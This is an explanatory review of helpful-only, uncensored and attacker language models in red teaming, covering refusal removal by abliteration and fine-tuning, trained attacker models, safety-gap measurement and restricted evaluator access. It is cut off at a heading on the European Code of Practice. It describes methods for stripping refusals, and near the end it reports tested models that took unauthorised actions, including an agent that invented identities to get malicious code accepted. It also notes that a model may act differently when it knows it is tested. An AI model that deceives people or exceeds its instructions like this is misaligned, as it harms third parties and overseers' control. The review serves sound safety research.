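# Helpful-Only and Uncensored Attacker Models: Defensive Uses, Access and the Risks of Release

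## What helpful-only, uncensored and attacker models are

A helpful-only model is a language model trained to comply with every request, including those an ordinary chatbot would refuse. AI laboratories make such models for testing and usually keep them in-house. An uncensored model also complies with nearly everything, because someone removed its refusals or nobody trained them in, but anyone can download it. An attacker model writes inputs meant to make another model, called the target model, misbehave. One model can fit several of these terms, and researchers use them loosely. For example, *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025) calls its models helpful-only, although their public release makes them uncensored models in the usual sense.

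All of these serve red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to US military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats. For AI, *STAR* (2024) adopts the definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, which calls red teaming "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, describes how criminals also use uncensored models, to produce malware and scams, and notes that people often make these models from legitimate ones.

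### Refusal training

*PsychoSafe* (2026) defines a refusal as a response that declines to comply with the request. Older chatbots often repeat a stock refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 bare refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 72% of them were identical. Newer models vary the wording and give reasons. Both kinds of refusal come mostly from refusal training, the part of training that teaches a model to decline requests judged harmful.

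Refusal training comes late in the making of a model. Developers first train a network to predict text across an enormous body of writing, where it picks up most of its knowledge, including chemistry and programming. They then fine-tune this base model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples until it behaves like an assistant. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gave this stage its best-known target, an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). Being harmless, in their account, includes politely refusing to help with dangerous acts and ideally recognizing disguised requests for such help. The group, at the AI company Anthropic, conceded that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and that people and cultures differ on what counts as harm.

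Four months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their crowdworkers produced two collections of conversations. For one, they asked a model for help with ordinary writing and questions, and picked the better of two answers at each turn. For the other, they tried to provoke the model, and picked the more harmful answer. A second network, the preference model, learned from these choices to score answers, and reinforcement learning then trained the assistant to give answers that scored highly. A preference model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other. What people reward as helpful is partly willingness to comply, and assistants trained only on the helpfulness data were "far easier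 to red-team".

An HHH model and its helpful-only counterpart can share the same base model and nearly all the same knowledge. Refusal training changes how the model responds to requests, but what it learned earlier stays in its weights, the billions of numerical parameters that make up the model. The model would lack that knowledge only if the developer had kept the material out of the training text.

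### Four ways to get a model that does not refuse

The laboratory that developed a model can most easily make a helpful-only version, because it holds the base model and the training data. It can leave out the harmlessness training, or add training that rewards compliance, and keep the result as a separate branch. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 post on research from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes, tested helpful-only versions of three of Anthropic's Claude models. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still sometimes refused harmful prompts. "Helpful-only" describes the aim of the training, so a tester has to measure how fully the model complies.

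Outsiders can do something similar with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, by fine-tuning it on examples in which the assistant complies. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports that one team removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, using 2024 technology. Fine-tuning on entirely harmless data sometimes weakens refusals by accident, too.

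Abliteration removes a model's refusals by editing its weights directly, without retraining. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Directions in that space often correspond to features of the text, such as its sentiment or language. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single direction on which refusal largely depends. When they erased this direction from the activations, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to comply. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Abliteration edits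 the weights to suppress this direction permanently. A stripped model is one whose refusals someone removed after training, whether by abliteration or by fine-tuning.

The experiment is also good evidence that a model's refusals are separate from its knowledge. Arditi and colleagues supplied no harmful answers, so whatever the edited models wrote came from knowledge already in their weights. Fine-tuning on compliant answers, by contrast, could teach a model new harmful content as well as the willingness to give it. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed after the edit, though accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell. However, the researchers used a classifier to label each answer safe or unsafe, which measures willingness but not whether the harmful advice was correct.

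It is less clear how literally to take the "single direction". The team called its result an existence proof, warned that it might not carry over to larger or proprietary models, and said the direction might represent something like "danger" instead of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals of the "I am not able to do that" sort. Pushing a model along any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect on how often it refused, and some components of refusal survived ablation. *Minionese* (2026) reviews work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who identified families of directions that can each mediate refusal, and by Zhao and colleagues, who separated a model's internal signal that a request is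 harmful from its signal to refuse. If so, a model can still register a request as harmful while it complies. The practical result of 2024 still stands, but the later work suggests that abliteration removes the main mechanism of refusal and may leave some others in place.

Training a model to write attacks is a different sort of project, because the aim is skill at a task and not compliance in general. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, set up the basic arrangement at the AI laboratory DeepMind:

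1. An attacker model writes test questions.
2. The target model answers them.
3. A classifier, here a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text, picks out the failures.

Given only a one-line instruction, their attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the chatbot's reply was offensive, and the rate rose above 40%. But the attacker's questions also became repetitive, with 78% containing the same word, so a tester who wants to cover many kinds of failure may prefer a weaker attacker with more variety. Much later work reports results of this kind as an attack success rate, the share of test behaviours for which an attack makes the target comply.

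An attacker model's own output can look innocent. Only 2.3% of the questions the untrained attacker wrote were offensive. A model is an attacker because of the job it does, and a laboratory could build one from a helpful-only model, a stripped model or, as Perez and colleagues did, a base model that never had refusal training.

### Jailbreaks, and models that refuse little

A jailbreak is an input that gets a refusing model to comply, for example by wrapping the request in a role-play. It doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts with the refusals in place, and a provider who learns of the trick can often block it. Sokhansanj distinguishes the two on the grounds that a jailbreak takes some skill each time, while a stripped model complies by design and people can pass it on freely. But the two may work in similar ways inside the model. Arditi and colleagues appended one known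 type of jailbreak, a machine-generated string of characters, to harmful requests. The string suppressed nearly all of the target model's activity along the refusal direction, and the activations came to resemble those for harmless requests. Abliteration suppresses the same direction for every input. The analysis covered one string and one small model, so it is only a hint about how jailbreaks work.

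Some open-weight models comply with many harmful requests even when nobody has modified them. Zhao and Dong put 100 misuse requests to several unmodified models before removing their refusals. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 99% of the requests and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B refused 89%, but the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, refused only 44%. After modification, all three refused between 0% and 3%. Sokhansanj, using a different set of unsafe requests, found that unmodified models complied with about a fifth of them on average and modified models with about four fifths. Developers can also release models without refusal training. Bai, Jones and colleagues point out that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, had no harmlessness training.

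A model can also refuse harmful requests without having been trained to. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, researchers fine-tuned base models only on harmless mathematics conversations, and some of the resulting assistants often refused harmful requests. Chatbot transcripts in the training data of recent base models may not fully explain this, because Askell and colleagues saw something similar in 2021. They gave a base model sample conversations with a polite assistant, none of which contained a refusal, and it often steered away from harmful behaviour. A refusal rate is therefore not enough to tell whether someone has stripped a model of its refusals. One also needs to know the model's history or compare it with the original.

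### From 2021 to 2026

Helpful-only models entered the published literature as a by-product of Anthropic's research on harmless assistants. Assistants trained for helpfulness alone served as the comparison that showed what harmlessness training added. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) used human attackers and released 38,961 of their attempts. It compared four types of model at three sizes. Models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless were harder to break at larger sizes, while the other types showed no such trend.

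By the end of 2022, researchers were using helpful-only models to help train harmless ones. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a "helpful-only AI assistant" answer harmful prompts, criticise its own answers against a written principle, and rewrite them. They then trained a harmless assistant on the rewritten answers. They wanted this assistant to explain its objections to harmful requests rather than dodge them, and warned that intensive training for harmlessness would otherwise produce a model that just refuses to be helpful.

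*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) trained a population of attacker models for multi-turn conversations. The attackers tended to change the subject when an attack was going badly.

Uncensored models emerged outside the AI laboratories in 2023. Enthusiasts had begun to build chatbots on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and many trained them on text written by ChatGPT. The chatbots learned ChatGPT's refusals along with its style. Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, objected in *Uncensored Models* that this imported the judgements of an OpenAI team whose reasons nobody outside could inspect. He released Llama-based models without those refusals, and 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* reported that the venture capital firm had given him a grant.

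The refusal-direction paper followed in 2024. It estimated that its method could remove refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing, but judged that this made removing them only marginally easier, since fine-tuning already worked. Software that automates the whole process later did more to widen the range of people who could do it. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report from May 2026, describes one such tool, Heretic, which can finish in a few minutes. An AI security executive quoted there said that the task once needed a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory and now needs only a cheap laptop.

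### Who holds each kind, and who can take it back

A laboratory that runs a model on its own machines can record every request, close an account or switch the model off. Users can run open weights on their own computers, even offline, where the developer cannot see what they do. A company that rents out access to an uncensored model could monitor its customers' requests, but few such services seem to exist. Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 offered on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, in October 2025. A download site can delete its own copy of a model but not the copies that users have saved.

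| Kind of model | Who holds it | Who can monitor its use | Can the holder withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH model offered as a service, jailbroken or not | The developer | The developer | Yes, and the developer can often block a known jailbreak |
| Helpful-only model | A laboratory, which may admit outside testers | The laboratory | Yes, unless the weights leak |
| Ordinary open-weight model, however much it refuses | Anyone who downloads it | Nobody, when it runs locally | No |
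| Uncensored model, including stripped models on public sites | Anyone who downloads it | Nobody, when it runs locally | No |
| Attacker model | The laboratory, company or academic group that built it | Its holder, until the weights are public | Only while the weights stay private |

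## Why red-teaming uses models that do not refuse

Testers use models that do not refuse for four jobs: writing attacks, measuring dangerous capabilities, producing harmful examples for training safeguards, and judging answers by a safety policy other than the model's own. A refusal interferes with each job in a different way. Some of these jobs may not require such a model, however. Experiments in 2026 suggest that testers can start with an ordinary safety-trained model and train it to write attacks.

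### Writing attacks

In the basic arrangement of 2022, the attacker model wrote its questions without access to the target's earlier answers. Many later systems work in a loop. The attacker starts with a goal, such as one behaviour from a test set, and proposes a prompt. A judge, usually another language model, scores how far the target's answer fulfils the goal, and the attacker uses the answer and the score to revise its prompt.

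The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the attempt limit is reached. The attacker's instructions state the harmful goal openly, so a safety-trained model in that role can recognise the goal and refuse at the start.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, write that safety-trained models "typically refuse to participate in red-teaming", but give no rate alongside the claim. Earlier studies mostly avoided this problem by using attackers with little safety training. Panfilov and colleagues instead fine-tuned 22 open-weight models to remove their refusals, then ran them against 29 targets in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker used published attack methods to try to make the target comply with 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. It had up to 25 attempts per request and succeeded if any of them worked.

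More capable models made better attackers. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. But success against a particular target depended on the difference between the two models. The team defined this capability gap as

gap = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and a and t are the exam scores of attacker and target, written as fractions. The median fit across targets was

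logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

By this formula, an attacker that scores 62% on the exam would break about 71% of the behaviours on a target that scores 38%. That rate would fall to about 31% if the two models had equal scores, and to about 8% if their scores were swapped. The fit leaves out a few early Llama models, which resisted attack far better than their exam scores would predict.

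A tester who can only use weak attackers will therefore overrate the robustness of a strong target. This is a good reason to want a capable attacker, but capable models have usually been trained to refuse. The study can't show how much removing refusals contributed, because every attacker in it had gone through the same removal process.

A model that refuses every time is easy to notice and replace, but one that attacks some goals and skips others is more troublesome because it produces a plausible but wrong figure. In an invented example, a test set has 100 behaviours, of which 20 are grave. The attacker writes attacks for only 4 of the 20 grave behaviours and for 72 of the 80 others, and each attack succeeds 30% of the time.

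| Behaviours | Attacks written | Expected successes | Reported success rate | Rate if the attacker wrote every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 grave | 4 | 1.2 | 6% | 30% |
| 80 others | 72 | 21.6 | 27% | 30% |
| All 100 | 76 | 22.8 | 22.8% | 30% |

The overall figure is too low by about a quarter, but the figure for grave behaviours is too low by a factor of five. A reader would conclude that the target guards especially well against the worst requests, when the attacker hardly tried them. If the four attempts are independent, there is also a 24% chance (0.7 to the fourth power) that none succeeds and the tester reports no grave failures.

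Dividing by the number of attacks written, instead of the number of behaviours, brings the average back to 30%, but it hides that the figure for the grave category is based on four attempts. Testers should report how many attacks the model wrote in each category, which would reveal the problem but not solve it.

### Measuring dangerous capabilities

When a model refuses to plan a cyberattack, the evaluator learns that it is unwilling but not whether it is able. On a scoresheet, the refusal looks the same as a failed attempt. Other people can get past the refusal by removing it from an open-weight model or by jailbreaking a model that a company hosts, so a developer who tests only the refusing version will underestimate what those people could do with it.

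Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried to measure this underestimate in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). They released software that removes an open-weight model's refusals and tests the model before and after. They applied it to Meta's Llama 3 models (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 billion to 72 billion). They removed refusals in two ways, by fine-tuning on a small set of harmful requests with compliant answers and by abliteration. They also fine-tuned some models on harmless data to see how much of the refusal training a user might undo by accident.

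The software takes three measurements:

- **Knowledge** is the model's accuracy on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves and stand in for dangerous knowledge. The software checks which of the four options the model considers most probable, so it gets an answer even from a model that is about to refuse.
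- **Compliance** is the share of openly harmful questions that the model answers. The team's set has 1,111 of these, on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.
- **Quality** is how well the model answers 100 trivia questions, which shows whether stripping has damaged it.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied a model's knowledge by its compliance to get its "effective dangerous capability." The safety gap is that figure for the model with its safeguards removed minus the figure for the original.

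Biology knowledge in the Llama 3 models rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and stripping barely changed it. But stripping raised the share of harmful questions the models answered from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. Effective dangerous capability therefore stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models, whatever their size, except the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied more often. Among stripped models it grew with size, so the gap between original and stripped versions widened. If, for illustration, the smallest and largest models both complied 95% of the time once stripped, the smallest would score 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 and the largest 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81, and the gap would grow from roughly 0.5 to roughly 0.8. Qwen 2.5 showed the same pattern.

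The team acknowledges that the product of two scores is a crude measure. It assumes that a model which does well on harmless exam questions would do as well on the harmful requests it agrees to answer. If the model would do worse, the measure overstates the danger. A model that knew nothing but complied with everything would still score 0.25, because it would get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right by guessing. In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a summary of the work, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) add that their datasets are small and may not bring out everything a model can do.

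A larger problem with citing the toolkit as proof that evaluators need stripped models is that stripping hardly changed the knowledge scores. A safety-trained model will readily show the knowledge that a multiple-choice exam tests, so an evaluator could have got about the same scores from the original models. The gap grows with size largely because of those scores.

When a test requires a model to carry out a harmful task, such as drafting a complete plan or working through an attack on a computer network step by step, evaluators need a model that does not refuse, because they can't grade work it hasn't done. Human uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with a model's help, need such a model for the same reason. Dombrowski and colleagues say the direct way to measure dangerous capability would be to give a model realistic dangerous requests and compare its replies with experts' answers.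 They knew of no benchmark that did this and thought publishing one could itself be dangerous.

They also reviewed what developers of open-weight models had disclosed by mid-2025. Meta said it had assessed Llama for chemical, biological and nuclear risks but gave no methods or results. Alibaba published a brief safety evaluation of Qwen 2.5, and DeepSeek published none. As far as the team could tell, neither Meta nor Alibaba had tested a version without refusals.

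### Producing harmful examples for safeguards

Many AI companies use classifiers to catch harmful requests and answers that a model's refusal training misses. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so its developer needs large amounts of both harmful and harmless text.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system of this kind from Anthropic. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the model's answer as it appears. Anthropic trained both on synthetic data, which language models wrote guided by a "constitution" that defines harmful and permissible kinds of content. When a new threat comes up, the developers can amend the constitution and generate new examples. Anthropic also used large pools of harmless text to keep the classifiers from blocking ordinary requests.

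This approach needs a model that will write the harmful half of the data. An ordinary assistant would probably decline to write much of it, especially in the most serious categories. The training data would then have the same gaps as the test report in the invented example above, and a safeguard classifier trained on few examples of the worst content may be least reliable on that content.

Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe this shortage in *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*. They wanted more examples of compliant answers to harmful requests, but these were difficult to generate because most high-performing models already give refusals, which were easy to collect. They also cite earlier projects that used helpful-only models to write text, including Constitutional AI and Rule Based Rewards (2024). For Rule Based Rewards, Mu and colleagues had a helpful-only model write responses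 to suit several different safety policies.

Harmful questions are easier to obtain than harmful answers. Dombrowski and colleagues generated their 1,111 questions with an ordinary released model from DeepSeek, then used a safety classifier to discard the harmless ones. Because of the risk, they did not publish answers. Ordinary models could probably write the training questions for a classifier that reads only users' requests. The case for using a helpful-only model is much stronger when the classifier reads a model's answers, because it needs examples of harmful answers to learn from.

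### Judging by a different safety policy

Developers increasingly use one model to train another. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model replaces the human rater in judging which of two answers is better, and the assistant learns from those judgements. This makes it cheap to train assistants to follow different safety policies. A company that serves toxicologists, for example, might want an assistant that discusses poisons more freely than a public chatbot.

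A safety-trained judge has already learned a policy of its own. Ko and colleagues give the example of a policy that allows information about dangerous substances if it is probably available on the web. When given this policy and an answer that meets it, a safety-trained model still calls the answer harmful, while a helpful-only model applies the policy as written. An assistant trained on the safety-trained model's judgements would learn that model's policy instead of the one the judge was given.

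Ko and colleagues set out to build a suitable judge from public data, with a method they call Refusal-Avoidant Instruction Learning (RAIL). It has three steps:

1. A classifier goes through the training conversations and removes those in which the assistant refuses. In data that pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, it removes the pairs in which the preferred answer is a refusal.
2. For some of the remaining pairs, the researchers replace the rejected answer with a refusal, so that the model learns to rank refusing below answering.
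3. They fine-tune a base model on the result in the usual way.

Most of the drop in refusals came from filtering them out of the training conversations. The team measured refusal rates on four sets of harmful or harmful-looking prompts. After the first stage of fine-tuning, a model trained on the original conversations refused 70.95% of the prompts, and one trained on the filtered conversations refused 28.76%. The finished model refused 15.06%. Adding refusals as rejected answers lowered the rate by less than three percentage points.

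The paper's headline result is that the RAIL model refused 30.28% fewer prompts than a stripped model, which the team made by fine-tuning a conventionally trained model on harmful examples. The stripped model refused 21.60% of the prompts, so the difference is 6.5 percentage points. The RAIL model refused 71.59% fewer prompts than the conventionally trained model, which refused 53.01%. Unlike the RAIL model, the stripped model had also lost much of its ability on some general tests.

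To test judgement, the team built a benchmark called HELP (Helpfulness Evaluation without Limitations from Policies) from 196 pairs of answers in an existing human-labelled dataset. In each pair, one answer is safe and the other is harmful but more helpful, and the model has to pick the more helpful one. The RAIL model did so in 69.90% of pairs, compared with 54.08% for Llama Guard 3, a safety classification model. The figure was 30.10% for the conventionally trained model and 19.39% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the most capable model in the comparison.

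GPT-4o consistently preferred the safe answer. Lack of ability does not explain its score, since guessing would score 50%. This is fairly strong evidence that safety training can override a judge's assessment of helpfulness. The evidence that the RAIL model judges objectively is weaker. The harmful answer is correct in every HELP pair, so a model that always picked the more harmful answer would score 100%. A fuller test would include policies under which the safe answer should win and check whether the judge's verdicts change with the policy. Ko and colleagues also propose using their model as the judge when training an assistant under a new policy, but they did not do this.

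### Training an attacker from a safety-trained model

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA chose to build their attacker from a safety-trained model, the small open-weight Qwen3-8B, instead of an uncensored one. They wanted an attacker that could take any goal described in plain language, including goals that were not in its training. For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, possible ways to disguise the request, and a checklist for deciding whether an attack had worked. Qwen3-8B wrote attacks from this material, a target model answered them, and a judge applied the checklist. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the attacks that succeeded.

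The best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goal it had trained on, against 33.89% for Qwen3-8B before attack training. On new goals it succeeded 29.35% of the time, against 20.87%. Another version, trained with Qwen3-8B as its target, reached 37.8% on the new goals. The original model achieved its success rates with its refusal training intact, though the instructions presented the task as security testing, which may have made it less likely to refuse.

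These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title. Most of the training goals concerned insults, slurs, sexual content and similar material. The new goals concerned code, such as malware or programs that use nonexistent software packages. None involved biological or chemical weapons, where a safety-trained model would be most likely to refuse. The automatic checks on the new goals were rough, and the malware check mainly looked for code in the reply. The team trained only one model and had no uncensored model for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether starting from an uncensored model would have worked better.

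Two months later, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft made part of that comparison in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026). They ran untouched, stripped and trained attackers against the same target, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The table gives the attackers' success rates on HarmBench. In the multi-turn attacks, the attacker had up to five turns.

| Attacker model | Type of attack | Untouched | Stripped | Trained to attack |
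|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Multi-turn | 60.0% | 55.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Single-turn | 33.0% | 25.5% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Multi-turn | 37.0% | Not tested | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Single-turn, with reasoning | 0.5% | Not tested | 71.0% |

Qwen2.5-14B did slightly worse as an attacker after its refusals were removed, though the differences are small enough that they may be chance. Other models altered this way also did poorly, including an abliterated Llama model that succeeded about 14% of the time. Training models to attack made far more difference, and the skill carried over to targets they had not trained against. The trained Qwen2.5-14B attacker succeeded on 82% to 88.5% of HarmBench behaviours against three other targets.

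This doesn't contradict Panfilov and colleagues, who found that stripped models could attack well. They gave their attackers more attempts and established attack methods to follow. Method made a difference in Bullwinkel and colleagues' own tests, where a version of GPT-4o with its refusals removed succeeded 11.5% of the time with their standard multi-turn instructions and 35.5% with a published technique.

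Qwen3.5-9B is the best evidence that refusal training can make a model useless as an attacker. Before further training, it succeeded on only 0.5% of the behaviours in HarmBench and none in a second test set, AdvBench. The researchers report that it typically deliberated at length and then refused to write the attack. Attacks can fail for other reasons, but success rates this close to zero suggest that refusals caused nearly all the failures. Qwen2.5-14B, an older model, mostly complied. The effect of refusals therefore depends heavily on the model, and a tester has to check each candidate.

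Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that removing refusals is "necessary but insufficient" for training an attacker. Their results support "insufficient" better than "necessary", because all their successful attackers began as safety-trained models whose refusals had not been removed beforehand. But they are right in the sense that an attacker trained this way no longer refuses, at least for this job. Qwen3.5-9B stopped censoring itself after about ten training steps, because the training rewarded it for committing to the attack. During multi-turn training, attackers also often began to answer the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt for the target, and the researchers had to penalise this. The tester does not need to obtain a helpful-only model at the start, but the trained attacker may need similar care.

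Trained attackers can also help produce harmful examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B target in alternation with an attacker, so that each adapted to the other. With the stronger attacker, the success rate of HarmBench attacks on the target fell from 18.8% to 4.7%, and the rate on a harder set of disguised requests fell from 85.9% to 21.2%. The target's compliance with harmless requests that looked harmful also fell, from 99.2% to 88.8% on one test and from 95.6% to 93.6% on another. The training used no helpful-only model, because the target itself produced the harmful answers whenever an attack succeeded.

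This method yields only the examples that the attacks can extract. The attackers settled on a few strategies, mostly requests framed as fiction, and the researchers suspect this is why the trained target remained fairly vulnerable to a well-known family of role-play jailbreaks. A developer who needs examples across every category of a written policy would do better with a model that writes them on request.

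Whether a judge model needs to be helpful-only depends on what it has to decide. Safety-trained models can recognise that an attack has worked, and both the NVIDIA and the Microsoft teams used them for this. Ko and colleagues found that these models have difficulty when they have to prefer an answer they were trained to treat as harmful. A helpful-only model seems to be needed for that task, although the evidence comes mainly from one benchmark of 196 pairs.

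Models that do not refuse are most clearly needed for measuring dangerous capabilities on open-ended tasks. A trained attacker could in principle jailbreak the model under test to draw out its abilities, but when the attack fails, the evaluator can't tell whether the model couldn't do the task or the attacker couldn't persuade it. The capability gap that Panfilov and colleagues measured implies that such failures become more common as targets become more capable than the available attackers. Jailbreaks would then be least informative about the most capable models, whose dangerous abilities evaluators most need to measure.

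## The case for restricted access through laboratories

Some tests need a model that does not refuse, but they can be run without publishing the model. A laboratory can keep it on its own machines and let outsiders it has vetted send it requests. The outsiders can see what the model can do, and the laboratory can log their requests and withdraw their access.

A laboratory can also give different users different kinds of access. An evaluator who measures how well a model plans a cyberattack needs its answers but usually not its weights. A security engineer who looks for flaws in her company's software needs fewer refusals on that subject, but does not need the model to answer questions about nerve agents. The laboratory can relax the safeguards for one group and keep them for everyone else, even when both use the same underlying model. Laboratories now have such arrangements for their own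 staff, outside evaluators and vetted security professionals.

### Inside the laboratory

A laboratory can test a helpful-only version of a model alongside the version meant for release. The difference between the two results shows how much the safeguards contribute. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites cases where companies reported only results with safeguards applied.

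OpenAI took more care to separate skill from willingness in November 2026, when it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. The company claimed that it did better than the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Without that condition, the better results might have reflected only fewer refusals. But these were OpenAI's own benchmarks, and the company has an interest in the outcome. Outside testers need to check such results, and they need the same kind of model to do so.

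### Outside evaluators

Developers already give government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. ExecutiveGov reported that they frequently did so for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. That month, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI that allow testing in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024 and had updated their agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

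The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had similar access. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with configurations it had not made public (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguard classifiers, the scores those classifiers produced and lists of known vulnerabilities. The testers looked for ways around the protections, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings.

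In a more recent test, AISI switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, gave the models internet access and set them cybersecurity tasks. In 10 of 122 runs, the models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of which involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test. Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had contributed, paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its monitoring.

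The episode weakens the claim that vetting makes these models safe to handle, because the people involved were about as trustworthy as evaluators get. Vetting protects against bad users but does little about a model that exceeds its instructions. On the other hand, Anthropic could pause the evaluations, which it could not have done if the testers had been running the model on their own computers.

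Independent organisations generally get less access than governments. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has seen a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and received a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Apollo, another evaluator, and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators generally see only a model's outputs, receive little technical information, much of which they cannot verify, and have days instead of weeks to work.

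The proposal defines three levels of access, so that companies and evaluators can at least say clearly which level someone received. Each level after the first includes everything in the level above it in the table.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, chain of thought, versions from different stages of training, helpful-only versions, classifiers on or off | The system prompt, broad topics in the training data, a description of the safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
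| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, probabilities of each output token, classifier responses | Settings used in deployment, detailed methods of internal evaluations | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | The model's internal activations and gradients, fine-tuning with any training objective, direct access to the classifiers | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Cases where the decision to release depends on the evaluation |

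Helpful-only models appear at the lowest level of access, alongside the option to switch off classifiers. An evaluator can query a helpful-only model over an ordinary connection to the laboratory's servers, without seeing the model's weights or learning much about how the laboratory built it. Restricted access can therefore work for the open-ended capability tests that most clearly need such a model.

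Restricted access works less well for tests that examine or change a model's internals. Evaluators who can only read outputs may miss some abilities. Charnock and colleagues cite studies of open-weight models in which changing the internals exposed dangerous capabilities that prompting had missed. They say outside evaluators had not yet tried this kind of access on a proprietary model, whereas researchers with an open-weight model can use it whenever they like. They think a laboratory could allow some of these methods through a remote interface or on its premises, so the lack of such access may reflect company policy more than a limit of restricted access. But testers who need these methods today can't count on a laboratory to allow them.

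More of one kind of access does not necessarily make up for less of another. For example, a hidden backdoor can be very hard to find from a model's outputs, even with the complete training data. Extra documents are of little use to someone who has only five days. Apollo raised the problem that Sonnet 4.5 might have rarely deceived anyone in tests either because it was honest or because it recognised that it was being tested. Fuller internal records would help evaluators tell which explanation is right.

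Actual practice was poor by the standards of this scheme. A week with Sonnet 4.5 falls well short of the 20 business days in the lowest level. The group nevertheless considers AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, arguing that contracts, temporary accounts and activity logs can control the risks, as they do for auditors in other industries. The argument is plausible, but it relies on an analogy with auditors, who could leak confidential records but do not gain a tool that can help with cyberattacks. The levels are also based on what companies had disclosed by January 2026, and some evaluators may have received more access in private.

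### The European Code of Practice

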